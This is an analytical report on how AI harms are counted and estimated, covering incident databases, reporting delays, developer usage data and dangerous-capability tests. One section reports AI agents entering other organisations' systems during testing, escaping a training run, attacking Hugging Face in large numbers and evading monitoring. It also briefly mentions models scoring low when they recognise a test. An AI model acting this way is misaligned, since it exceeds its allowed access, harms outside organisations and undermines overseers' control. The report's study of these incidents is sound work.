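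Reporting of harm can change faster than harm itself. Allmendinger and colleagues found that the share of companies warning investors of any AI harm rose from 13% at the end of 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, to 57% in the third quarter of 2026. Only 6% of the new warnings came within a year of a similar incident at the same company, so most companies seem to have been responding to general attention to AI.

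To turn a count into a rate, researchers need a denominator, such as miles driven or conversations held. For most AI products, only the developer has that figure. Self-driving cars are an exception, because US law requires companies to report certain crashes and the industry publishes mileage estimates. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 reported crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, an increase of 90%. They estimated that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. The rate therefore fell from 9.4 crashes per million miles to about 5.4.

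The 2025 mileage is uncertain because it rests partly on figures from one company, Waymo, and on a guess at its share of the industry. The two estimates of that share, 49% and 68%, give a rate of roughly 4.4 to 7.5 crashes per million miles. The rate fell under either estimate. A complete account would also subtract the crashes that human drivers would have had on the same journeys.

Both the crash rate per mile and the total number of crashes matter to a safety budget. The rate fell, which suggests that the cars were becoming safer, but there was more harm left to prevent because the total rose. A safeguard that removes a tenth of all crashes would have prevented about 54 in 2024 and 102 in 2025, so it would have been worth more in the second year despite the lower rate. Without a measure of use, such as miles driven, nobody can tell whether a rising count of harms comes from worse systems,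 wider use or better reporting.

### What pushes the counts up

Duplicates are the simplest cause of overcounting. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) searched 17 kinds of source for failures of AI agents and found 602 candidates, but 115 were duplicates. Removing them left 487 records, so the original list was 24% too long.

Automated collection can overcount incidents much more. The OECD monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to become separate events. A single death can produce one entry when it happens, another when the family sues and a third when the case settles. In their study of self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues found 77 matching entries for 2025 in the monitor, but only three individual cases. The other entries were repeats or general stories about how chatbots respond to vulnerable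 users.

Researchers who merge such records must weigh the risk of combining separate incidents against the risk of counting one incident twice. Allmendinger and colleagues told their language model to keep two records apart when in doubt, because a wrong merger would erase a real incident. This rule is sensible, but it leaves some duplicates in the total.

Allegations also add to the counts. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harm, and Allmendinger and colleagues include harm claimed in lawsuits. If a court later finds that the AI system played no part, the entry was an overcount. When a report didn't establish whether anyone had suffered harm, Li and colleagues coded the worst plausible outcome. In one case, a chatbot had persuaded a user to have a dog put down, and the researchers assumed that the decision was wrong and that the owner suffered greatly.

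The definition of an incident can matter even more than these errors. Of Kumar and colleagues' 487 records, only 184 involved actual harm to somebody. Most of the others were weaknesses that researchers had found or attacks they had demonstrated. The correct count is therefore 487 or 184, depending on the definition. The proportion involving harm also depends on who publishes. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, 24% involved actual harm, but that rises to 31% without the 75 records from one research website. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for AI agents, which could influence what they looked for and how they classified it. They make no claim about how often agents fail.

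If the definition of an AI incident widens over time, the count rises even if nothing else has changed. The OECD's definition covers harm to which AI contributed indirectly, including violations of labour and intellectual property rights. Li and colleagues excluded the OECD's monitor partly because they considered its definition too broad. The monitor lists 9,218 incidents, or 14,530 events if hazards are included, which is 58% more. The OECD also replaced its classification method in November 2024 and has been relabelling older events to match. Comparisons across that date may be misleading where the relabelling is unfinished.

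### When a count is a lower bound

Mengesha and colleagues argue that so many harms go unreported that even a database with some overcounting probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most harms. Whether this is true for a particular harm depends on how the amount of underreporting compares with the amount of overcounting.

Suppose there are *N* real cases, a share *r* of them reaches the database, and each of those produces *d* entries on average, including false ones. The database then contains N × r × d entries, which is below *N* only if r × d is less than 1. With 77 entries for three cases, *d* is about 26, so the count is a lower bound only if fewer than about 4% of real cases reach the database.

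Harmful chatbot conversations almost certainly meet that condition. Deaths in which a chatbot played a part may not, because families sue and newspapers cover the lawsuits. For harms that authorities track closely, even slight duplication pushes the count above the true number. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the US aviation authority's reporting systems. With coverage that high, the count is too high if each reported collision produces more than 1.1 entries on average.

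Converting entries into numbers of victims can also produce errors. For the same self-harm question, a language model found 12 matching entries for 2025 in the AI Incident Database and estimated that they covered between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. Nearly all of that estimate came from two general stories. One covered an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, which is not the number who received a harmful answer. The true number could therefore be lower than 10,014.

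Removing duplicates, general stories and weak allegations makes the claim much stronger. The three individual cases are a better minimum than the 77 entries, although these also depend on reports that the chatbot contributed to the harm. If the recorded harm alone exceeds the cost of a safeguard, this minimum can settle the spending decision. Otherwise, the decision depends on how many cases are missing from the records.

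### Estimating the missing cases from two lists

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and then counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Epidemiologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many cases of a disease their records have missed.

Suppose one list of AI incidents comes from newspapers and has 200 cases, another comes from hospital records and has 150, and 30 cases are on both. The newspapers caught 30 of the hospitals' 150 cases, or 20%. If they also caught 20% of all cases, the total is 200 / 0.2 = 1,000. In general,

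estimated total = (size of list 1 × size of list 2) / number of cases on both.

The two lists together contain 320 different cases, so the method implies that both missed another 680.

This works only if being on one list doesn't make a case more likely to be on the other. AI incident databases violate that condition, because they draw on the same news. Suppose there are again 1,000 real cases, but the press covers only 250 of them. One database picks up 60% of the covered cases, or 150, and another independently picks up half of them, or 125. They should have about 75 cases in common, which gives

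150 × 125 / 75 = 250.

The method correctly estimated the number of cases the press covered, but it missed the other 750. The bias factor is 4, and adding a third database that relies on the same newspapers wouldn't reduce it.

The estimate can be too low even if the two lists come from separate sources. For example, two unconnected lists might each catch half of 200 dramatic cases and 5% of 800 private ones. Each list would then have 140 cases, with about 52 on both, which gives an estimated total of 377 instead of the true 1,000. Estimating the two groups separately gives the correct 200 and 800, but the estimate of 800 depends on an overlap of just two cases, so chance could easily double or halve it.

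Matching errors have the opposite effect. If researchers fail to recognise a third of the shared cases in the newspaper example, the overlap falls from 75 to 50 and the estimate rises from 250 to 375. This is closer to the true 1,000 only because the two errors happen to partly cancel.

Kumar and colleagues reject using duplicates among their sources to estimate how many failures went undisclosed, because the sources overlap and are not random samples. A useful second list of failures would have to come from outside the press, such as from hospitals, insurers, courts or compulsory reports to regulators.

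### Surveys of victims

Surveys can also reach people whose cases never made the news. The US Federal Trade Commission faces a similar problem with consumer fraud, because most victims never complain to it. It adjusts reported losses for underreporting and gives a low and a high estimate.

An invented example shows why the range can be wide. Suppose victims report losses of $1 billion and a survey finds that 5% of victims complain. If people are equally likely to complain whatever they lost, the true total is $20 billion, a bias factor of 20. But people who lose their life savings may complain more often than people who lose $50. If $600 million of the reported losses came from cases so large that every victim complained, only the other $400 million should be multiplied by 20. The true total is then $8.6 billion, and the same survey result gives a bias factor of 8.6.

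A survey about AI harm would also depend on victims knowing that AI was involved. Fraud victims usually discover that they have lost money, but they may never learn that the voice on the phone was synthetic. Other victims might not know that they were harmed at all. Surveys are therefore most useful for harms that victims can recognise, such as fake intimate images, though some victims will not want to tell an interviewer.

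### Compulsory reports

Compulsory reporting could supply a list of incidents that doesn't depend on journalists or victims. For example, the crash reports required for self-driving cars give a nearly complete public count of a defined kind of event, although several companies may report the same crash.

The laws written for AI are less useful to outsiders. The European Union's AI Act provides for reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems to national authorities, and for reports on the most powerful general-purpose models to the EU's AI Office. It doesn't require anyone to combine or publish these reports, and Mengesha and colleagues note that its definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would call serious. California's law covers only a handful of frontier developers, and only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a system.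 New York's law, which takes effect in 2027, is similarly narrow. Neither state's law requires the developers' reports to be made public.

Mengesha and colleagues therefore expect current and forthcoming rules to add little to the public data. Regulators may learn a good deal from the reports, but other researchers won't be able to use them to check the databases or estimate what the press has missed. Even if a state announced that it had received no reports in a year, the thresholds are so high that millions of smaller harms could still have occurred.

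## Developers' usage data and late discoveries

AI developers can count harms that never reach a public database. When someone tells a chatbot that they plan to kill themselves, no journalist sees the conversation, but the company that runs the chatbot usually has a record of it. Developers also have records of what their systems do during training and testing. But they count only the harms they search for and recognise, and they decide how much of what they find to publish.

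### Signs of distress among ChatGPT users

Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's figure that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning. It comes from *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), one of the few counts that a developer has published. In the same post, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania and that 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

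Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* gives the number of weekly users at the time as 800 million, a figure from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The percentages therefore correspond to

0.07% × 800 million = 560,000 people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania, and

0.15% × 800 million = 1.2 million people a week with signs of suicidal planning.

The figure for emotional attachment is also 1.2 million. Some people belong to more than one group, so adding the three numbers gives too high a total. No one outside OpenAI can turn the weekly figures into yearly ones. The yearly total for people showing signs of suicidal planning could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if they were the same people every week, to about 62 million, if they were different people each week.

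OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such rare percentages considerably, because its detection system flags some people by mistake and misses others. Suppose the 560,000 is the number of people flagged. If the system wrongly flags 3 in every 10,000 people who have no symptoms, about 240,000 of the flags are false and 320,000 are real. If it also catches only 80% of the real cases, there are about 400,000 real cases in all. If it instead wrongly flags only 1 in every 100,000 people without symptoms but catches half of the real cases, the total is about 1.1 million. Both systems would be right about more than 99.9% of users, yet the two totals differ by a factor of almost 3. OpenAI's post gives neither error rate.

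### From a sign to a harm

Mengesha and colleagues found only three individual cases of chatbot-related suicide or self-harm in the United States in the OECD's monitor for the whole of 2025. The 1.2 million people a week are people in distress, and most of them would probably have been in distress without ChatGPT, so comparing them with those three cases doesn't show that the public record misses nearly all the harm. A case counts as harm from the system only if the system gave a bad answer and a better one would have prevented the outcome.

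Suppose 5% of the 1.2 million people, or 60,000, receive a bad answer, and one in 1,000 of those comes to harm as a result. The system then causes 60 cases of harm a week, or about 3,100 a year. Treating every sign of distress as a harm would overestimate the total by a factor of 20,000, while a public record of three cases a year would underestimate it by a factor of about 1,000. Both fractions are invented, and either could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

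ChatGPT may also help some of these people, for instance by persuading them to call a crisis line. If it prevents 100 cases of harm a week and causes 60, it does more good than harm overall. The 60 cases still matter when setting a safety budget, because better safeguards could prevent them without reducing the benefit.

Lawsuits are another public record, but counting them gives the number of claims rather than events. *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, a Reuters story in Hindustan Times, mentions more than 30 suits against OpenAI over one mass shooting in British Columbia. In October 2026, eight US states also sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others.

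Outsiders would need to know the share of bad answers in ordinary use to judge whether a safeguard is worth its cost. OpenAI reports that an update cut the rate of unsatisfactory answers in conversations about self-harm and suicide by an estimated 65%, but it doesn't give the rate before or after. If each of the 1.2 million people has one such conversation a week, the update would have prevented 78,000 bad answers a week if the rate fell from 10% to 3.5%, but only 7,800 if it fell from 1% to 0.35%. The company publishes error rates from its tests on difficult conversations, such as 9% for the new model on suicide, but these don't represent ordinary use.

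### Agents that acted without permission

Companies also learned in 2026 that some of their AI agents had entered other organisations' computer systems during training and testing. They discovered several of these cases weeks or months after they happened.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models entered the systems of three organisations | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
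| An OpenAI agent entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 24 September |
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | Between 9 and 16 July | July, after Hugging Face told OpenAI | 21 July |
| An OpenAI agent escaped during a training run | 20 September | By 25 September | 25 September |

The dates for Anthropic come from its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In the most serious incident, an Anthropic model reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, harmful software that a model had published ran on 15 real systems.

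Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the Australian case from documents tabled in parliament. While researching medical spending, the agent obtained non-public data from the portal early on 19 June Australian time (18 June in the United States). OpenAI says its review found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

The attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, was the most severe case OpenAI had found by early October. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026) describes the attack based on a lawsuit California filed against OpenAI in November. According to the state, about 700 agents took part, and Hugging Face's security team spent two weeks repairing the damage. Nairametrics' *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations after rogue AI agent incidents* (2026) reports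 that Meta disclosed its own breach in August.

These losses are tiny compared with the sums in economic models of extinction. The incidents matter more as evidence that developers can lose control of their agents without knowing it.

### What turned up when companies searched

Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. It found all three breaches by the next day, although the earliest dated from April. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a similar review after the same attack. An attack noticed by its victim therefore led the two developers to find at least four other breaches that had gone undetected.

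The victims could not have reported these breaches themselves. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had detected anything. Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). If the developers had not searched, the number of known breaches would have stayed at zero, regardless of how many had occurred.

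The absence of known cases before July 2026 was therefore very weak evidence that agents were under control. The burst of disclosures from July to September is also poor evidence of a sudden rise in harm, because the companies had only just started searching. To compare periods, researchers need to know how thoroughly each company searched the records from each one.

Anyone estimating harm from a developer's data also needs to know which records the developer searched. Anthropic checked 141,006 test runs in which its models could have reached the internet, and six of them had led to a breach. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs. Applying Anthropic's rate to those would give a bad estimate, of more than 40,000 harmful runs per billion. Anthropic was checking cybersecurity tests, in which the models had instructions to break into a system, and most training runs include no such instructions.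 But Anthropic was looking for one particular kind of failure, so its search could easily have missed others.

Even an automatic alert doesn't help if people misread it. California alleges that on 27 June, before the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alarm when agents were searching for weaknesses inside their test environment. The state says OpenAI took this for part of the test and continued.

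In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Infobae, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such cases. Anyone who relied on the public reports would therefore have underestimated the company's own count by a factor of about 3.

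That factor applies to losses of control, not all of which harm outsiders. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the 80 are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has ruled on the state's claims. The number could also grow. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September and expected its review to take months. The count of organisations is separate from the 80, since a single incident can affect several organisations.

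### Why recent months look safer than they were

A researcher counting breaches by AI agents on 1 July 2026 would have found none of the table's cases for April, May or June. By the end of September, the researcher would have found June's Medicare breach and at least one April breach by Anthropic's models. This reporting delay makes the latest months look safer than they were, because many of their incidents have not yet been reported.

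Sorting incidents by report date creates a different error. The OECD's monitor dates its entry on Anthropic's breaches, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), to 1 September, although the breaches happened between April and July. A chart based on entry dates would show the problem starting in September, five months after it began.

During an outbreak, recent case counts are too low because test results for many of the latest infections are still pending. Epidemiologists correct for this delay by measuring how quickly earlier cases were reported and scaling up the recent counts to match. The same correction can be applied to AI incidents, as an invented example shows.

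Suppose 100 incidents happened last winter and all have since been reported. Twenty were public by the end of the month in which they happened, a total of 50 one month later, 80 after two months and all 100 after three. On 30 September, a researcher estimates the total for each recent month by dividing the number of known incidents by the share that should be public by then.

| Month of the incident | Known on 30 September | Share usually known by then | Estimated total |
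|---|---|---|---|
| June | 20 | 100% | 20 |
| July | 16 | 80% | 20 |
| August | 10 | 50% | 20 |
| September | 5 | 20% | 25 |

Known incidents fall by three quarters from June to September, but the estimated totals rise slightly, so a company that cut its monitoring budget because of the apparent fall would be making a mistake. The September estimate is very uncertain, though. If 3 or 7 incidents had become public by chance instead of 5, the estimate would have been 15 or 35.

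The correction also assumes that incidents become public as quickly as before. If companies began searching their records in September and 40% of that month's incidents were already public, the estimate of 25 would be about twice the true total of 12 or 13. If delays grew longer, for instance because companies started waiting for their lawyers to approve every announcement, the estimate would be too low. The correction leaves out incidents that never become public. If a quarter of incidents never do, September's total should be about 33 rather than 25.

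The delays themselves are also easy to underestimate. The training-run escape of 20 September became public within five days, compared with 97 days for the Medicare breach. This doesn't necessarily mean that reporting got faster, because by the end of September people could only know about September incidents with short delays. An incident from the same week with a 97-day delay would become public just after Christmas.

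Spending on better monitoring would shorten the time a company takes to discover a breach, but the delay after discovery depends mostly on the company's willingness to disclose it. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the breach and another 29 to email the Australian agency responsible, and the public learned of it two weeks later. Anthropic took about three months or longer to discover its earliest breach and published six days after that.

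### What developers gain or lose by disclosing

OpenAI explained the wait in Australia by saying it had wanted to finish its investigation and give agencies a detailed account. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company has since acknowledged that it should have shared its early findings sooner. On 16 September, it published a policy of leaning towards disclosure even when it isn't sure an incident is significant.

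Companies also have a legal reason to avoid recording harm. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, explains that a written record of harm can become evidence in a lawsuit against the company that wrote it. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, says many companies instead collect complaints and bug reports, which cover some of the same events without calling them harm. He advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements in a way that doesn't add to their liability. This could make products safer without giving outsiders any more data.

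OpenAI told California about more than 80 losses of control, and the state then used the number against the company in court. Other developers may conclude that it is safer not to count. But withholding details is also legally risky, since the state accuses OpenAI of refusing to hand them over. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems in other industries rarely work both for learning from mistakes and for punishing them, because the prospect of a fine discourages voluntary reports. They suggest separate systems for the two purposes.

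Disclosure can also benefit a company, especially if the story will come out anyway. Anthropic used its announcement to contrast its breaches with OpenAI's. It pointed out that it had found its breaches through its own review, that its models had not broken out of a secure environment, and that its newest model had stopped once it identified the target as real. Meta also blamed a misconfigured test.

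OpenAI emphasised how capable its agents were. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the company called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" for the world. The California Attorney General calls OpenAI's statements "self-serving" and objects that they encouraged "science fiction fantasies" about rogue AI, arguing that the attack was a foreseeable result of careless testing. The complaint doesn't explain how OpenAI benefits. A story about unexpectedly powerful agents could advertise its technology to investors and make the attack seem like a problem for the whole industry. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI responded to the lawsuit by saying that all large developers face such risks and denying that it systematically neglects safety.

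OpenAI waited four weeks to tell Australia about a breach it already knew of, and it had disclosed only about a third of the known losses of control. The incentive to seem dangerous may affect how a company describes an incident that has already come out, but it doesn't seem to outweigh the incentive to keep others quiet. An estimate based on company statements could therefore include too few incidents and exaggerate the ones it includes. Counting concrete losses, such as records taken or weeks of repair work, avoids some of the exaggeration but still leaves out undisclosed incidents.

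### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators with access to a company's records could look for the missing incidents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements OpenAI announced in November 2026. Apollo Research will test whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring during the company's largest training run of a particular type. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

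An evaluator could check a random sample of a company's records to estimate how many incidents the company has missed. Suppose a company knows of 80 incidents. An evaluator independently checks the records of a random tenth of its runs and finds 12 incidents, of which 8 are on the company's list. The company has then found about two thirds of its incidents, and the true total is about 80 × 12 / 8 = 120. This is the capture-recapture method again, but a random sample avoids the problem of both lists depending on the same news.

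The accuracy of the estimate depends on what the evaluator can sample. According to Inc. Russia, Apollo Research can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI may withhold material to protect its security and intellectual property. If the company monitored the agreed periods closely, the evaluator might find 12 incidents, of which 11 are already on the list. The estimated total would then be only 87, when the true number is 120.

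The evaluators also depend on the company for access, which could make them reluctant to publish results that would embarrass it. None of the four assignments that ITPro describes involves checking ChatGPT users' conversations, so OpenAI's estimates of how many users show signs of psychosis or suicidal planning would still rely on its own measurements.

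## Tests of dangerous capabilities

Company records can reveal harm only after it has happened. Capability tests are meant to find the danger earlier. Testers give a model a harmful task under controlled conditions and see how much of it the model can do. Companies use the results to decide whether to add safeguards or delay a release, so errors in the results directly affect safety spending.

A test score is not yet an estimate of harm. Somebody also has to estimate how many people would attempt the attack and how much damage each success would do. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, multiply the three quantities:

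expected harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success.

One of their cases is ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. They assume that criminals attack large organisations this way 50,000 times a year without AI, and that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add 10% to that number. In a British government test, the model completed a simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 runs, so they give the extra attempts a 60% chance of success. With $4 million of damage per success, the extra harm is

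5,000 × 0.6 × $4,000,000 = $12 billion a year.

Only the 0.6 comes from a test. If the true chance were 30%, the answer would be $6 billion.

### Weak elicitation

Elicitation is the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full ability. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, or because the testers gave it too little time or the wrong tools. A more persistent attacker might succeed with the same model, so weak elicitation makes estimates of harm too low.

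The 6 of 10 result comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. Taking over its simulated network, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reported that the model completed all the steps in 3 of 10 runs. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that it did so in 6 of 10.

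AISI attributes the improvement to a newer checkpoint (a later version of the same model) and doesn't say whether anything else about the test changed. Chance could explain some of the difference. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still beat the earlier one by at least this much about 18% of the time. But in 3 of 10 runs the newer version also completed a second simulated network, which the earlier one had never done, so the model probably did improve. Ten runs of each version are too few to show by how much, and there is no evidence that better elicitation contributed.

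The effect of elicitation is easier to see when only the budget changes. AISI also has a set of shorter hacking tasks, on which it limits models to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) per task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sometimes failed one of the six longest tasks under that limit, but solved it every time without the limit. On the simulated network, Anterola and colleagues cite gains of up to 59% when testers raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens. AISI expects that scores would have kept rising beyond 100 million, and a criminal group hoping for a large ransom could afford a larger budget.

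A model that recognises a test may also score too low, as Bengio and colleagues warn.

### Tests that have become too easy

AISI keeps its token limit so that it can measure each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete at a given success rate. Without the limit, the newest models solve so many tasks that AISI can't calculate a horizon. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview solved all six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt. The longest takes 12 hours, so a model that could complete 100-hour tasks would have got the same score.

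AISI therefore understates models' capabilities so that it can compare them. Its horizons are useful for measuring progress, but they underestimate what an attacker could achieve.

METR, which measures time horizons on software tasks, has the same difficulty. It put Mythos Preview's horizon, at a 50% success rate, at "at least 16 hours", and only 5 of its 228 tasks are that long. A calculation that uses 16 hours as the horizon treats a lower limit as an estimate. If a serious attack takes an expert 24 hours, a model with a 16-hour horizon would usually fail at it and one with a 40-hour horizon would usually succeed, but METR can hardly tell the two models apart with its tasks.

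### The biology trial

Tests on a computer can't show whether a model would help someone do hands-on laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a laboratory with 153 people who had very little laboratory experience. Of these, 77 had the internet and the leading AI models of the time, and the other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence.

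The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

This difference is not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to show that AI doesn't help. The researchers chose the number of participants by assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish. The tasks turned out to be much harder, and so few participants finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI doubled the odds of finishing. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the completion rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by about 2.6.

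Hong and colleagues also analysed all five tasks together. They estimate that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability that it helps at all. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, which makes it weaker evidence than a planned one, but other findings also suggest that AI helps. More of the AI group than of the internet group reached each of 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group.

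Counting "no significant difference" as zero in a harm estimate can leave out large possible harms. Suppose that attacks by novices would cause an expected $100 million of harm a year without AI (an invented figure). If AI multiplies their chance of success by 1.42, it adds $42 million. Across the interval, the effect ranges from $26 million less harm to $162 million more. Zero is inside that range, but it isn't the best estimate, and a budget based on it would not account for the possible $162 million. These figures apply only if AI doesn't lead more people to attempt attacks.

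The participants may have got less out of the models than other people would. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to look at. This makes the study a realistic test of what untrained people could do, but a poor guide to what someone with months of practice could do. However, Hong and colleagues found no sign that people who used the models more did better at growing cells.

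The models were also out of date when the paper came out in February 2026. The last session was in August 2025, and GPT-5 became available only in the final weeks of the trial. According to Anterola and colleagues, scores on a test of practical virology knowledge rose from about 41% for GPT-5 to 52% for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. Human experts score about 22%. Newer models may therefore help novices more, but it is hard to guess how much more, because the trial's participants got only modest help from models that already outscored experts on written tests. Hong and colleagues advise against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

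### When every release looks safe

Companies often judge a new model by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to some baseline. This makes sense for a single release, because holding back a model protects few people if anybody can already download an equally capable one. On this reasoning, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends only light checks for downloadable models well behind the frontier.

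The method misses accumulated risk when each release raises the baseline. Suppose that each new model makes a serious attack 10% more likely than the best existing model does, and that every company considers a 10% increase acceptable. After ten releases, the risk is 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 times the starting level, although no company has exceeded the limit. Measured against the original baseline, the risk would have more than doubled by the eighth release. Two companies could also release equally dangerous models in the same week, and each could truthfully say that its model added no risk beyond the other's.

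*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, calls this gradual rise a "boiling frog" effect. It adds that a model no more capable than its rivals can still increase the total harm, because some harms, such as those from bad answers to suicidal people, grow with the number of users. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that the overall risk could grow exponentially, and points out that a company can withdraw a model it runs on its own computers but not one that people have downloaded.

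A fixed baseline would prevent this, but companies don't agree on one. OpenAI's threshold for biological risk compares a model with the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks refers to a world without generative AI. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use. Including models that rivals haven't released yet in the baseline would make matters worse because, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains, each company could then excuse its own recklessness by expecting the others to be reckless.

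The right baseline depends on the decision. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know what difference the release would make, given what will remain available anyway. A government setting a safety budget needs to know the total harm from all models, because its spending can reduce harm from any of them, including those that added little when they came out. Adding up companies' marginal estimates may miss much of that total, because each estimate counts only the harm a model adds beyond its latest rival.

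### Conditions that exaggerate the danger

AISI's simulated networks were easier to attack than most real ones. They had no staff or software defending them, and a model wasn't penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. It also started with access to the network, which a real attacker must first obtain. Elsewhere in their paper, Anterola and colleagues put the chance of obtaining that access at 60%. Including this step in the ransomware calculation would lower the chance of success from 60% to 36% and the $12 billion figure to $7.2 billion, before accounting for defenders.

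Hong and colleagues used models without the filters that normally block dangerous questions, and they supplied the laboratory and materials. Testing without filters is right for a model that people can download or might steal, but it overstates the danger of a chatbot on a company's website to the extent that the chatbot's filters work.

Practical obstacles outside a test also limit how much AI can help. Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and the attacker must complete all of them. Perfect help with one stage can raise that stage's chance of success only to 100%. If novices could already plan an attack 80% of the time, a perfect planning assistant would multiply their overall chance of success by at most 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. If they completed a laboratory stage only 5% of the time, perfect help there could multiply their overall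 chance by 20. Models have reached the top scores on written questions about planning, where the possible gain may be small, but there are few good tests of the later stages.

This argument is weaker when there are several ways to complete a stage. If three independent routes each have a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 27%, so an estimate based on a single route would be too low. Anterola and colleagues also expect automated laboratories and design software to make the physical stages easier.

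Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports some sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, yet its launch caused no catastrophe. This is some evidence that high scores don't quickly lead to enormous losses. But OpenAI had classed GPT-5.5 as a high cyber risk and released it with extra safeguards, so safety spending prompted by testing may be part of the reason there was no catastrophe.

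### From ten runs to $68 billion

Anterola and colleagues apply their formula to ten types of cyberattack, from mass phishing emails to attacks on infrastructure such as power grids. They start with an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, divide this among the ten types, and calculate that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add a total of $67.9 billion a year. They present the figures as an illustration of the method because most of the inputs are their own guesses.

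The table shows what happens to the total when one assumption changes. The rows marked with an asterisk are new calculations from their figures.

| Assumption | Extra expected loss per year |
|---|---|
| Main calculation: the model completes 6 of 10 runs | $67.9 billion |
| The model completes 2 of 10 runs | $55.9 billion |
| The model completes no runs | $49.9 billion |
| The success rate comes from expert estimates of each attack stage (8.4%)* | $52.4 billion |
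| AI-assisted defence prevents half of the extra losses from common attacks | $43.1 billion |
| AI-assisted defence prevents all of those losses | $18.3 billion |
| Existing attackers also reach the higher success rates* | $164 billion |
| Cybercrime costs $100 billion a year without AI | $13.6 billion |
| Cybercrime costs $1 trillion a year without AI | $135.8 billion |

The test result has little effect on the total. Even a model that never completed the simulated attack would add $49.9 billion, because most of the total comes from phishing, email fraud and other common crimes that the test doesn't measure. If poor elicitation had hidden the model's ability completely, the bias factor for the total would be only 67.9 / 49.9 ≈ 1.4.

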